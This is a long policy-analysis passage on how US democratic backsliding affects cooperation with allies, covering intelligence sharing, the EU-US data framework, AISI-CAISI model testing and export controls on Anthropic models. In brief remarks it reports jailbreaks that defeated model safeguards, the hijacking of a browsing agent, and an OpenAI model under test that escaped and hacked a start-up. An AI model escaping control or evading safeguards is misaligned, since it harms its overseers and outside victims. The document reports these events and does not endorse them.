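The clearest official statement came from the Netherlands. In October 2025 the heads of the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they gave the Americans and sometimes no longer shared information, deciding case by case. Akerboom said the services were alert to the politicisation of their intelligence and to human rights violations. Both men still described relations with the American agencies as good, and their services had deepened cooperation with several European ones.

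These reasons are close to backsliding itself, because they concern how the American government works rather than anything it had done to the Netherlands. The Dutch had some cause for concern. ASPI's *Australia and the upending of US intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council in May 2025 and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency three months later. The council had contradicted the administration's claims about a Venezuelan gang, and the agency had doubted Trump's account of how much damage American bombs had done to Iran's nuclear programme. The office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, said that she was removing officials who had themselves politicised intelligence. An ally cannot easily tell which side is right, but if either is, American intelligence has been politicised and the ally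 has reason to be careful.

In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. Britain had shared it so that the US Coast Guard could stop the boats and arrest their crews, but in September the American military began destroying the boats and killing the people on board. British officials reportedly believed that the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (2026), published by CIPS, a research centre at the University of Ottawa, gives the same reason. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called the story false, and the administration maintained that the strikes were lawful because the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Downing Street declined to comment on intelligence matters.

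If the report is accurate, Britain acted on a specific fear of misuse, not on a general judgement about American democracy. Weak checks on the president may have contributed to that fear. He ordered the strikes without authorisation from Congress, and that autumn the Senate twice voted down attempts to require it for military action in the region. But the Senate chose not to use its power to act, which could reflect party loyalty or agreement with the strikes as much as institutional decline.

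Allies had faced similar problems before 2025. After an American drone strike killed his father in Pakistan in 2011, Noor Khan asked the English courts to rule on whether British officials could lawfully provide information for such attacks. The courts refused to decide, partly because they would have had to judge the conduct of the United States. In 2017 British police stopped giving the United States information about the Manchester bombing after American officials leaked it to the press. They resumed within about a day, after receiving assurances. Neither problem depended on a decline in American democracy, although the second arose in Trump's first term, when some scholars already saw one.

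Washington has also used the partnership as a bargaining tool. CIPS reports that Canada was threatened with removal from the Five Eyes in 2025 because it would not accept Trump's tariffs. Peter Navarro, the trade adviser whom the *Financial Times* had named as the source of the idea, denied it. In 2026 a leaked Pentagon memo suggested that the White House had threatened to stop supporting British sovereignty over the Falkland Islands because Britain was unenthusiastic about the war with Iran. Allies can also withhold intelligence from Washington. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* argues that the United States and Israel appeared to have carried out their plans without coordinating with other allies in real time, which made it riskier for those allies to share intelligence.

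These cases suggest that intelligence services decide whether to share a particular piece of information based on how they expect a partner to use it. Backsliding affects that expectation, but so do the partner's military plans and its record of leaks. The Dutch and British restrictions were narrow, since neither country left a partnership or stopped sharing altogether. AISI could similarly limit what it gives CAISI without ending their agreement.

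### A data agreement that relies on American watchdogs

EU law gives the European officials who decide whether companies may send personal data to the United States less discretion than intelligence services have. Companies may send the data freely only if the United States protects it about as well as the EU does. *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026) explains that the United States makes general promises about data protection, and the European Commission then decides whether they are good enough. The EU's treaties also require an independent authority to supervise data protection.

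The EU's highest court has struck down two such decisions, Safe Harbour in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, both after complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. The court objected to American surveillance laws and to the lack of a proper way for Europeans to challenge surveillance. The legal test concerns the level of protection, so the court did not need to find that American democracy was declining. V-Dem still classed the United States as a liberal democracy at the time of both rulings.

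The present agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023. By November 2026 more than 3,700 organisations were taking part, according to Duball, in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. The Commission relied on three American bodies to make the promises believable:

| American body | Its role in the framework | Why critics doubt its independence |
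|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Acts against companies that break their privacy promises | The president can now remove its members without giving a reason |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Reviews whether intelligence agencies follow the agreed limits | Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025 |
| Data Protection Review Court | Decides Europeans' complaints about surveillance | It sits within the Justice Department and rests on an executive order |

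The removals left the oversight board with one member, too few for a quorum, so it could not begin new reviews or issue formal reports. Two of those dismissed, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that Trump had acted unlawfully, but an appeals court suspended the ruling while the government appealed. The administration argued that the Constitution lets a president remove such officials at will.

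Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had already asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court rejected his case on 3 September 2025, despite the two earlier annulments (Wery 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). The court judged the framework by the facts and law of July 2023, when the Commission approved it, so the ruling did not settle whether the framework was still sound after the dismissals. The court noted that the Commission had to keep monitoring for changes. Latombe appealed, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

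The Supreme Court's ruling on the FTC, *Trump v. Slaughter*, gave the framework's critics a new argument on 29 June 2026. The same day, Schrems's organisation, noyb, published *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, which pointed out that the Commission's decision refers to the independent FTC 259 times. It also warned that Trump could change the order behind the review court at any moment. Schrems wants the Commission to withdraw the decision in an orderly way and is preparing another challenge, though he had not lodged it by mid-November. That challenge might be more dangerous to the framework than Latombe's appeal, because the Court of Justice said in the first Schrems case that it should also consider what had happened since the Commission's decision.

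Officials on both sides defend the agreement. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, told a conference in November that the FTC still had the power and the duty to enforce companies' promises. He added that most complaints would go to a company, a dispute service or an arbitrator long before they reached the FTC. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, and that the Commission was still assessing it.

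Greenstein's argument works for an ordinary complaint about a company that ignores a customer, but less well if the White House wants the FTC to leave a favoured company alone, and that is when independence matters. Klingvall's distinction is correct, but the other two bodies in the table deal with government access, and one of them lost most of its members.

The Commission has left the framework in place for nearly two years since the dismissals, as a realist would have predicted. It has a strong interest in doing so because thousands of European organisations rely on American cloud providers (The Hague Insider, *Could a US Supreme Court ruling bring down the EU-US Data Privacy*, 2026). But EU law lets a private campaigner challenge the framework in court whether or not European governments want to keep it, and the judges must then examine American oversight even if nobody can prove that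 an American agency has misused anyone's data.

Data transfers would not stop immediately if the framework were lost. Klingvall noted that companies could still use standard contracts and other legal tools, and many did so between 2020 and 2023, when no general agreement was in force. But relying on these contracts was risky. In May 2023 Ireland's privacy regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for using them to send Europeans' data to the United States.

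## Safety testing and access to frontier models since 2023

Cooperation on testing frontier models has never had the kind of legal support that lets critics challenge the EU-US data framework in court. Companies voluntarily let Britain's AISI examine unreleased models, and AISI works with its American counterpart, CAISI, under a memorandum that either government could drop at any time. Because the parties made few firm commitments, testing is more useful for studying how an American administration behaves when very little stops it from changing its mind than for finding broken promises.

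### From Bletchley to the first joint tests

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain and the United States each announced a testing institute around the same time, and leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. None of this had the force of law. British ministers set up their institute inside the technology department, and the Biden administration put the American one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

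The United States and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum on AI safety testing in April 2024. Their AI safety institutes agreed to align their methods, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model and explore exchanging staff. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

Before the end of the year, the institutes published the results of two joint pre-release tests, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own experiments on whether the model could assist with dangerous biology, exploit software flaws or do an AI developer's work, and the two then compared findings. They also tried to defeat Sonnet's safeguards, and the American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks (ways of phrasing a request so that a model ignores its restrictions)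 usually worked. Few other forms of AI cooperation have required as much trust as this testing, in which two governments examined the same unreleased product, shared their findings and published an unflattering result.

An international network of AI safety institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States was its first chair, and the other members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Several members had already run trial tests on the same Meta model, partly to learn why laboratories get different results from the same test.

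The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, represents the EU in the network. It had also opened a separate dialogue with the American institute in April 2024 on tools for evaluating models. Unlike AISI, the AI Office is a regulator. Companies can legally refuse AISI access to their models, but since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models on the EU market and fine their providers. The US government, which employs the office's American colleagues, objects to some of the rules the office enforces.

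### New names and narrower missions

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would focus on crime and national security, and not on bias or free speech. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the same month. NIST soon dismissed about 70 probationary employees, far fewer than the roughly 500 predicted in early reports.

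In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept the job of testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but was also given the diplomatic job of helping to protect American companies from what the administration considers burdensome foreign regulation. European regulators might therefore be unsure which job a CAISI official is doing in a given meeting. Neither this change nor the renaming of the British institute weakened a court or a legislature.

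Joint work continued despite these changes. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported in September 2025 that CAISI and AISI had both been testing their systems. CAISI had found a way to take control of an OpenAI agent that browses the web for its user, and AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. America's V-Dem score fell steeply that year, so cooperation between the two institutes did not simply decline with it. The network dropped "safety" from its name that December, and Britain became its coordinator.

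A more troubling change came in June 2026, when officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still show its results to AISI in private, and there can be good reasons to keep a test secret, especially one that describes how to break into something. But publication had let outsiders compare CAISI's findings with what politicians claimed about them, and within days outsiders had a strong reason to make that comparison.

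### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By then the administration was rethinking its dislike of AI safety measures. Anthropic's Mythos models can search huge amounts of code for unknown flaws and combine them into an attack. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release.

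Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. By several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips or other hardware (Stanciuc 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

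The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason for the directive. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's case as told by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. According to Sacks, the method made a cyberweapon usable, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws.

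Anthropic later tested the claim, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one working exploit in Amazon's report. If so, the order denied foreign hackers very little that they did not already have. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and officials may have worried more about future jailbreaks than about this one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a jailbreak that worked on every kind of request could have exposed abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

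AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Three days after the launch, the order covered British nationals on the same terms as Chinese nationals.

### A 2018 law and a new reading of it

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department had often used such letters to block sales of chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that the letter cited:

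- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Congress passed the first, and the department wrote the second. The order therefore rests on more formal legal authority than most American AI policy does, but neither source fits it well. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is an odd basis for denying access to a Danish hospital, for example. Mayer Brown also points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department concluded that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed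 a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that most members thought the department lacked that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the foreigner actually receives the technology. Fable 5's users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on enormous numbers of its answers. But under existing regulations, sharing the version of a program that a computer runs with a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

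Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and found the legal framework at least plausible, because some of the model's answers might be controlled technology. That argument could support limits on dangerous answers, but it is much harder to use it to justify banning all foreigners from asking the model anything.

### Europe's reaction and the return of access

The G7 leaders were meeting that week in Evian, France, with several AI executives present. Ursula von der Leyen told them that Europe and the United States needed to be "strong partners in AI" and that both sides would benefit if Europeans could use the best models safely. Hürriyet Daily News also reported, in *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*, that the EU had been negotiating access to Mythos for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, when the order arrived. Commission and ENISA officials planned to meet Anthropic in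 San Francisco the next day. Sobhan (2026), however, reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

Lutnick eased the order in two steps. In a 26 June letter quoted by Fortune (2026), he praised "significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which were more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Foreign employees of Anthropic and of these partners could also use it. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 at first returned only to American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated with the government over Glasswing's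 foreign partners.

Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

OpenAI was in a similar position by then, as the White House had asked it to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a CNBC report that both companies would need official approval for their partner lists. A White House official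 denied that the government approved releases and called participation voluntary.

### What Congress and the courts did

CyberScoop found members of both parties wary of the June order from the start. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what legal authority, technical evidence and review process lay behind it (*Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office). They asked for an answer by 26 June, the day Lutnick made his first concession, though nothing in the public record connects the two.

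Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that no such review had taken place before the letter and that the law did not require one (S&P Global (2026)). So no official responsible for relations with Britain or the EU had to approve the order, which cut off both.

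Kessler also said the government had acted on its own assessment of the risk, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if CAISI advised caution on 12 June and changed its opinion after more tests, or if it thought the safeguards were excellent but the model was too dangerous to depend on them. A published report would probably settle the matter, but CAISI had stopped publishing.

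The courts never ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The firm said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Any plaintiff would have had limited grounds for a challenge, because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the law under which American courts usually review agency decisions. The department can still apply its novel reading of the act to future models.

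A federal court restrained the administration in a related dispute. In February, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

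This history led some people to suspect that the June order was also a punishment. Hegseth had publicly celebrated it. The Cato Institute argued that if the danger was real, the government should have restricted other companies' models as well, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected to using export law selectively against a company in disfavour. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted more cautiously that nobody outside government knew why officials had chosen Anthropic. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion but doesn't remove it, because it came before OpenAI's launch and was not an order like the one Anthropic received after launching.

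### Washington asks to go first

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI. Anthropic had released the model only to American organisations. People in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier models from then on.

On 24 September, two days after Trump met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the United Nations, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed it the next day. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs. A senior administration official told Politico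 that the aim was to make American systems secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that Washington had treated every new frontier model this way.

There are three ways to read Anthropic's decision:

- Anthropic chose to leave AISI out for reasons of its own, such as cost, speed or a wish to keep a sensitive model in few hands.
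- The White House had already made its request in private, and Anthropic was complying with it.
- Nobody had asked, but Anthropic remembered June and did not want to give Lutnick a reason to restore the controls.

The dates alone do not show which reading is right. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was coordinating with the government to widen access at home and abroad, which fits the second and third readings better than the first. The official's claim that the policy was settled also favors those two readings, but it is hard to reconcile with AISI's work on Fable 5 before its June launch. Either the policy was newer than the official implied, or it allowed British testers access once the Americans had finished. If the third reading is right, a foreign government lost access without anyone in Washington requesting that outcome, and a count of official acts would not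 include it.

The security reason for the request deserves to be taken seriously. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and giving each additional organisation access increases the risk of a leak. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the request followed a series of incidents that had worried officials about AI and cybersecurity. If the leading companies were British, Britain might well want to repair its own systems first.

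Even if there is a case for American testers to review a model first, it doesn't justify excluding the UK's AISI, which can still test the model before launch if there is enough time. If a company finishes a model 40 days before launch and the American review takes 30, AISI has ten days. If the company finishes it 30 days before launch, AISI sees the model when the public does, and its findings come too late to change the release. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so a British team that looks at the model early may find something the Americans missed.

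No British statute obliges a company to submit a model to AISI, so ministers could only complain. On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed itself and that developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The White House gave no public reason for the change.

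### An accord, a task force and a set of deadlines

The reversal came during a wider change in American policy. On 29 September Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* that the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. On 4 October Trump announced a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Five days later the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

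On 3 December the White House announced AI safety deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These steps go further than many people expected from an administration whose vice-president had told the Paris summit that he had not come to discuss AI safety. Hardly any of them rest on an act of Congress:

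| Step | Date | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| US-UK testing memorandum | April 2024 | An agreement between two governments, without legislation |
| Invitation to share models before release | 2 June 2026 | An executive order, voluntary for companies |
| Ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12–30 June 2026 | The 2018 export control act, under a new interpretation |
| Request to withhold models from AISI | Reported 24 September, reversal reported 11 October | An informal request |
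| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary commitments |
| Incident reporting | Announced 9 October 2026 | An instruction from the task force |
| Safety teams and outside auditors | Due 31 December 2026 | Commitments under the accord |

The incident reporting rule is the hardest to classify. The task force worded it as an obligation, but Congress had passed no general law requiring such reports. A company that refused would probably have more to fear from another export control letter than from a fine. Kessler had made a similar point in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A voluntary system backed by that threat can work quite well for as long as the officials who run it want it to. A later president could end it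 quickly, and no document that a court would enforce sets out AISI's place in it.

### How the three explanations fare

The argument that backsliding makes states worse partners implies that they will reverse policy suddenly between elections, make policy by discretion and have agencies that outsiders cannot check. All three happened in 2026. The June order also fails the earlier test for an ordinary policy dispute because the government did not announce it beforehand, its legal basis was doubtful and it lasted 18 days. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at the July hearing, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

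A president facing stronger checks would quite possibly have done something similar. The Biden administration tried in January 2025 to control exports of the most advanced models' weights, although it did so through a published rule with exceptions for Britain and some EU countries. Some members of Congress want the government to have more power to stop a model. After an OpenAI model under test escaped and hacked a start-up in July, a Democrat and a Republican introduced an AI Kill Switch Act (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)).

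A strong legislature can also treat an ally far worse than Trump treated AISI. British scientists had helped to build the first atomic bomb, and Franklin Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill that the two countries would keep working together after the war. In 1946 Congress broke that commitment, openly and lawfully, by making it illegal to share atomic secrets with any country, including Britain. Most members did not know about the promise. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

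Stronger checks would therefore probably have changed how the June order was issued more than its purpose. If the department had used its ordinary licensing procedure, the State Department could have asked why the order treated Britain like Russia. If the department had needed to publish criteria, Anthropic could have met them before the launch. Both steps would have benefited foreign partners, who could have anticipated the decision.

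Realists can explain the request to test first. The United States had the models, Britain wanted them, and Washington protected its own computers before its ally's. Realists have more trouble explaining why Washington's first response to more alarming models was to shut its allies out, since shared danger should have drawn the testers closer together. On the day the June controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the best models to nuclear weapons. If officials think of a model mainly as a weapon, their fear that it will leak can outweigh the benefit of an ally's help in testing it.

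Nationalism only partly explains the two episodes. It is evident in the official's remark about American companies and in the response of the Pentagon's chief information officer, who greeted the June order with "America First. Always" (AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026)). But the administration's nationalism had until then been commercial. The administration wanted the whole world to run on American AI, and the June order gave foreign customers a strong reason not to rely on it. Disputes over regulation explain even less, because neither episode concerned a European or British rule. V-Dem's finding that free expression has declined in Britain does not seem to have mattered either, since the administration's stated reason for the September request was the security of American systems, not any failing at AISI.

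America's V-Dem score was 0.57 both when the White House made its request and when it withdrew it. Its voters were as nationalist as before, and its lead over Britain was about as large. These conditions therefore cannot by themselves explain the October reversal. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the end of an American test, the arrival of the new task force or something Burnham said, but the public record does not show which.

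Weak checks could still explain why the policy was so easy to change, but the disruptions of June and September are limited evidence of this because the same leap in models' hacking ability lay behind both. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-constrained government has a 2% chance each month of changing who may test American models, and a loosely constrained one has a 10% chance. If each change were independent of the others, the chance of two or more within a year would be about 2% for the first government and 34% for the second, and two changes would be strong evidence of weak constraints. With a shared cause, the evidence is weaker, since the leap in hacking ability might have pushed a well-constrained government into two hurried decisions as well.

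## AI treaties, international forums and common EU rules

The agreement between AISI and CAISI is a memorandum that no parliament had to approve. On 5 September 2024, the United States, Britain and the EU signed a more formal agreement, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which is the first binding international treaty on AI. It is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU. The Council's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which a court in Strasbourg enforces. The United States is not a member of the Council, but it can join the AI convention because it helped to draft it.

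### What the convention requires

Countries that join the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) promise to keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems, consider whether to ban some uses, and give people a way to complain. For example, a city that used AI to decide who received housing benefit would have to document the system and give rejected applicants enough information to contest the decision.

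Governments have more freedom in how they apply the convention to private companies. They can apply its principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. A government can change its choice at any time, so it could relax its commitment on companies without leaving the convention.

The exemptions are broad:

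- **National security:** a country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, although these must still respect international law and its democratic institutions.
- **National defence:** the convention does not cover it at all.
- **Research and development:** systems that are not yet available for use are exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

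These exemptions exclude most of AISI's and CAISI's work from the convention, because the institutes test unreleased models for dangers to national security. The convention also leaves out most of the issues in the transatlantic dispute over technology rules. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

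Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, said in a comment quoted by SecurityWeek that the duties were so broad and "fraught with caveats" that she seriously questioned whether anyone could enforce them. The wording gives her some support, since it requires governments only to adopt measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine the courts or the separation of powers.

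### Why backsliding could hollow it out

No court or inspectorate enforces the convention. Each government reports on its own conduct within two years of joining and periodically after that. The parties meet to discuss problems and make recommendations, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Each government must also set up a domestic body for day-to-day supervision and keep it independent.

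This makes the convention unusually vulnerable to backsliding. A government that weakens its courts and watchdogs also weakens the bodies that are supposed to hold it to the treaty. If a country's police used AI to search the opposition's private messages, for example, the interior minister might call the programme a matter of national security. The exemption would not cover a programme that violated human rights law or attacked democratic institutions. But the country's own judges and AI watchdog would be best placed to object, and a backsliding government may have appointed both.

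Other countries could complain at a meeting of the parties. They could also limit a country's participation in those meetings if the Council of Europe had expelled it for a serious violation or, if it was not a member, had cut relations with it on similar grounds. Both are drastic steps, and many governments would have stopped sharing sensitive information with the country long before either happened.

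Weak enforcement also makes the convention easy to sign. Georgia signed on the first day, less than four months after its parliament passed a law, despite mass protests, requiring many foreign-funded groups to register as serving a foreign power. Chiba and colleagues noted the same readiness to sign human rights treaties.

### Who has ratified it

| Party | Signed | Ratified by December 2026 | What remains |
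|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 September 2024 | No | The president has to send it to the Senate, and two-thirds of the senators voting have to approve |
| United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | No | Ministers have to put it before Parliament, which can delay it |
| European Union | 5 September 2024 | Yes, on 15 May 2026 | Nothing |

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, and only the EU had ratified. The convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. Even if four more countries had ratified the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

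The EU ratified the convention on behalf of all its members, so they are not listed separately. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that members of the Parliament approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Ratification was fairly easy because the EU intends to meet most of its obligations through the AI Act, which it had already passed.

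Britain has no such law. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate on 23 June in which a peer asked when the government would ratify the convention. The minister gave no date, but said the convention was flexible and created no new human rights obligations.

American ratification is much less likely. The Senate cannot vote on a treaty until the president submits it, and 67 senators would then have to agree if all 100 voted. Joe Biden did not submit this treaty in the four months between signing it and leaving office, and Donald Trump has not submitted it either. The Democrats who take over the Senate in January 2027 cannot make Trump submit it, and they would need many Republican votes if he did.

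A president could try to join the AI convention without the Senate's approval. Barack Obama's administration joined a treaty on mercury pollution this way in 2013, arguing that existing American law was enough to carry it out. But a later president could leave the AI convention just as easily, on about three months' notice.

### What leaving the ECHR would change

Two British opposition parties, the Conservatives and Reform UK, have promised to take the country out of the ECHR, which they regard as an obstacle to deporting people and controlling immigration. Self (2026), in *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*, reported on 27 November that Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, would require all the party's candidates to commit to withdrawal.

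Lawyers disagree about whether Britain would have to leave the Council of Europe if it left the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). Adelmant, Çalı and colleagues (2025), in *Examining 10 reasons to stay in the European Convention on Human Rights*, think it probably would, by choice or by expulsion. Lord Wolfson, the Conservatives' chief legal spokesman, doubted that the Council would want to exclude a country of Britain's importance. He gave this view in advice commissioned by his party, which the UK Human Rights Blog (2025) describes as legal analysis, not policy. The legal blogger obiterj (2025), in *Does membership of the Council of Europe require adherence to the European*, replied that the Council now treats adherence to the ECHR as essential, whatever its founding documents require. Richard Ekins, who heads the think-tank Policy Exchange's project on judicial power, expects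 that Britain would at worst become an observer, like other friendly states.

Britain could join or stay in the Council of Europe's AI convention even if it left the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) or the Council itself, since countries outside the Council can belong to it. If Britain left the Council, it would lose its vote in the Committee of Ministers, which approves amendments. Leaving the ECHR would reduce what the AI convention required of Britain, because the main duty is to keep AI consistent with a country's existing human rights obligations. The convention also requires remedies only to the extent that a country's other international obligations do.

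If the UK withdrew from the European Convention on Human Rights, Britons would also lose the right to take a case to the European Court of Human Rights when British courts give no remedy. In 2023 the court ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester on the Moscow metro. After withdrawal, a Briton in a similar position would have to rely on British law alone.

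A British government that won an election on a promise to leave the ECHR, and then left lawfully, would be carrying out its voters' wishes but also removing an outside check on itself. Adelmant and colleagues point out that no democracy has ever left, and that Greece left only under military rule. Wolfson answers that countries such as Canada and New Zealand protect rights well without an international court. Britain's partners would therefore have to look at what replaced the ECHR.

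### Four summits

Because the declarations from AI summits bind nobody, they show mainly which ideas governments were willing to endorse in public.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main declaration | Emphasis | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, so governments should study the risks together | Yes | Yes |
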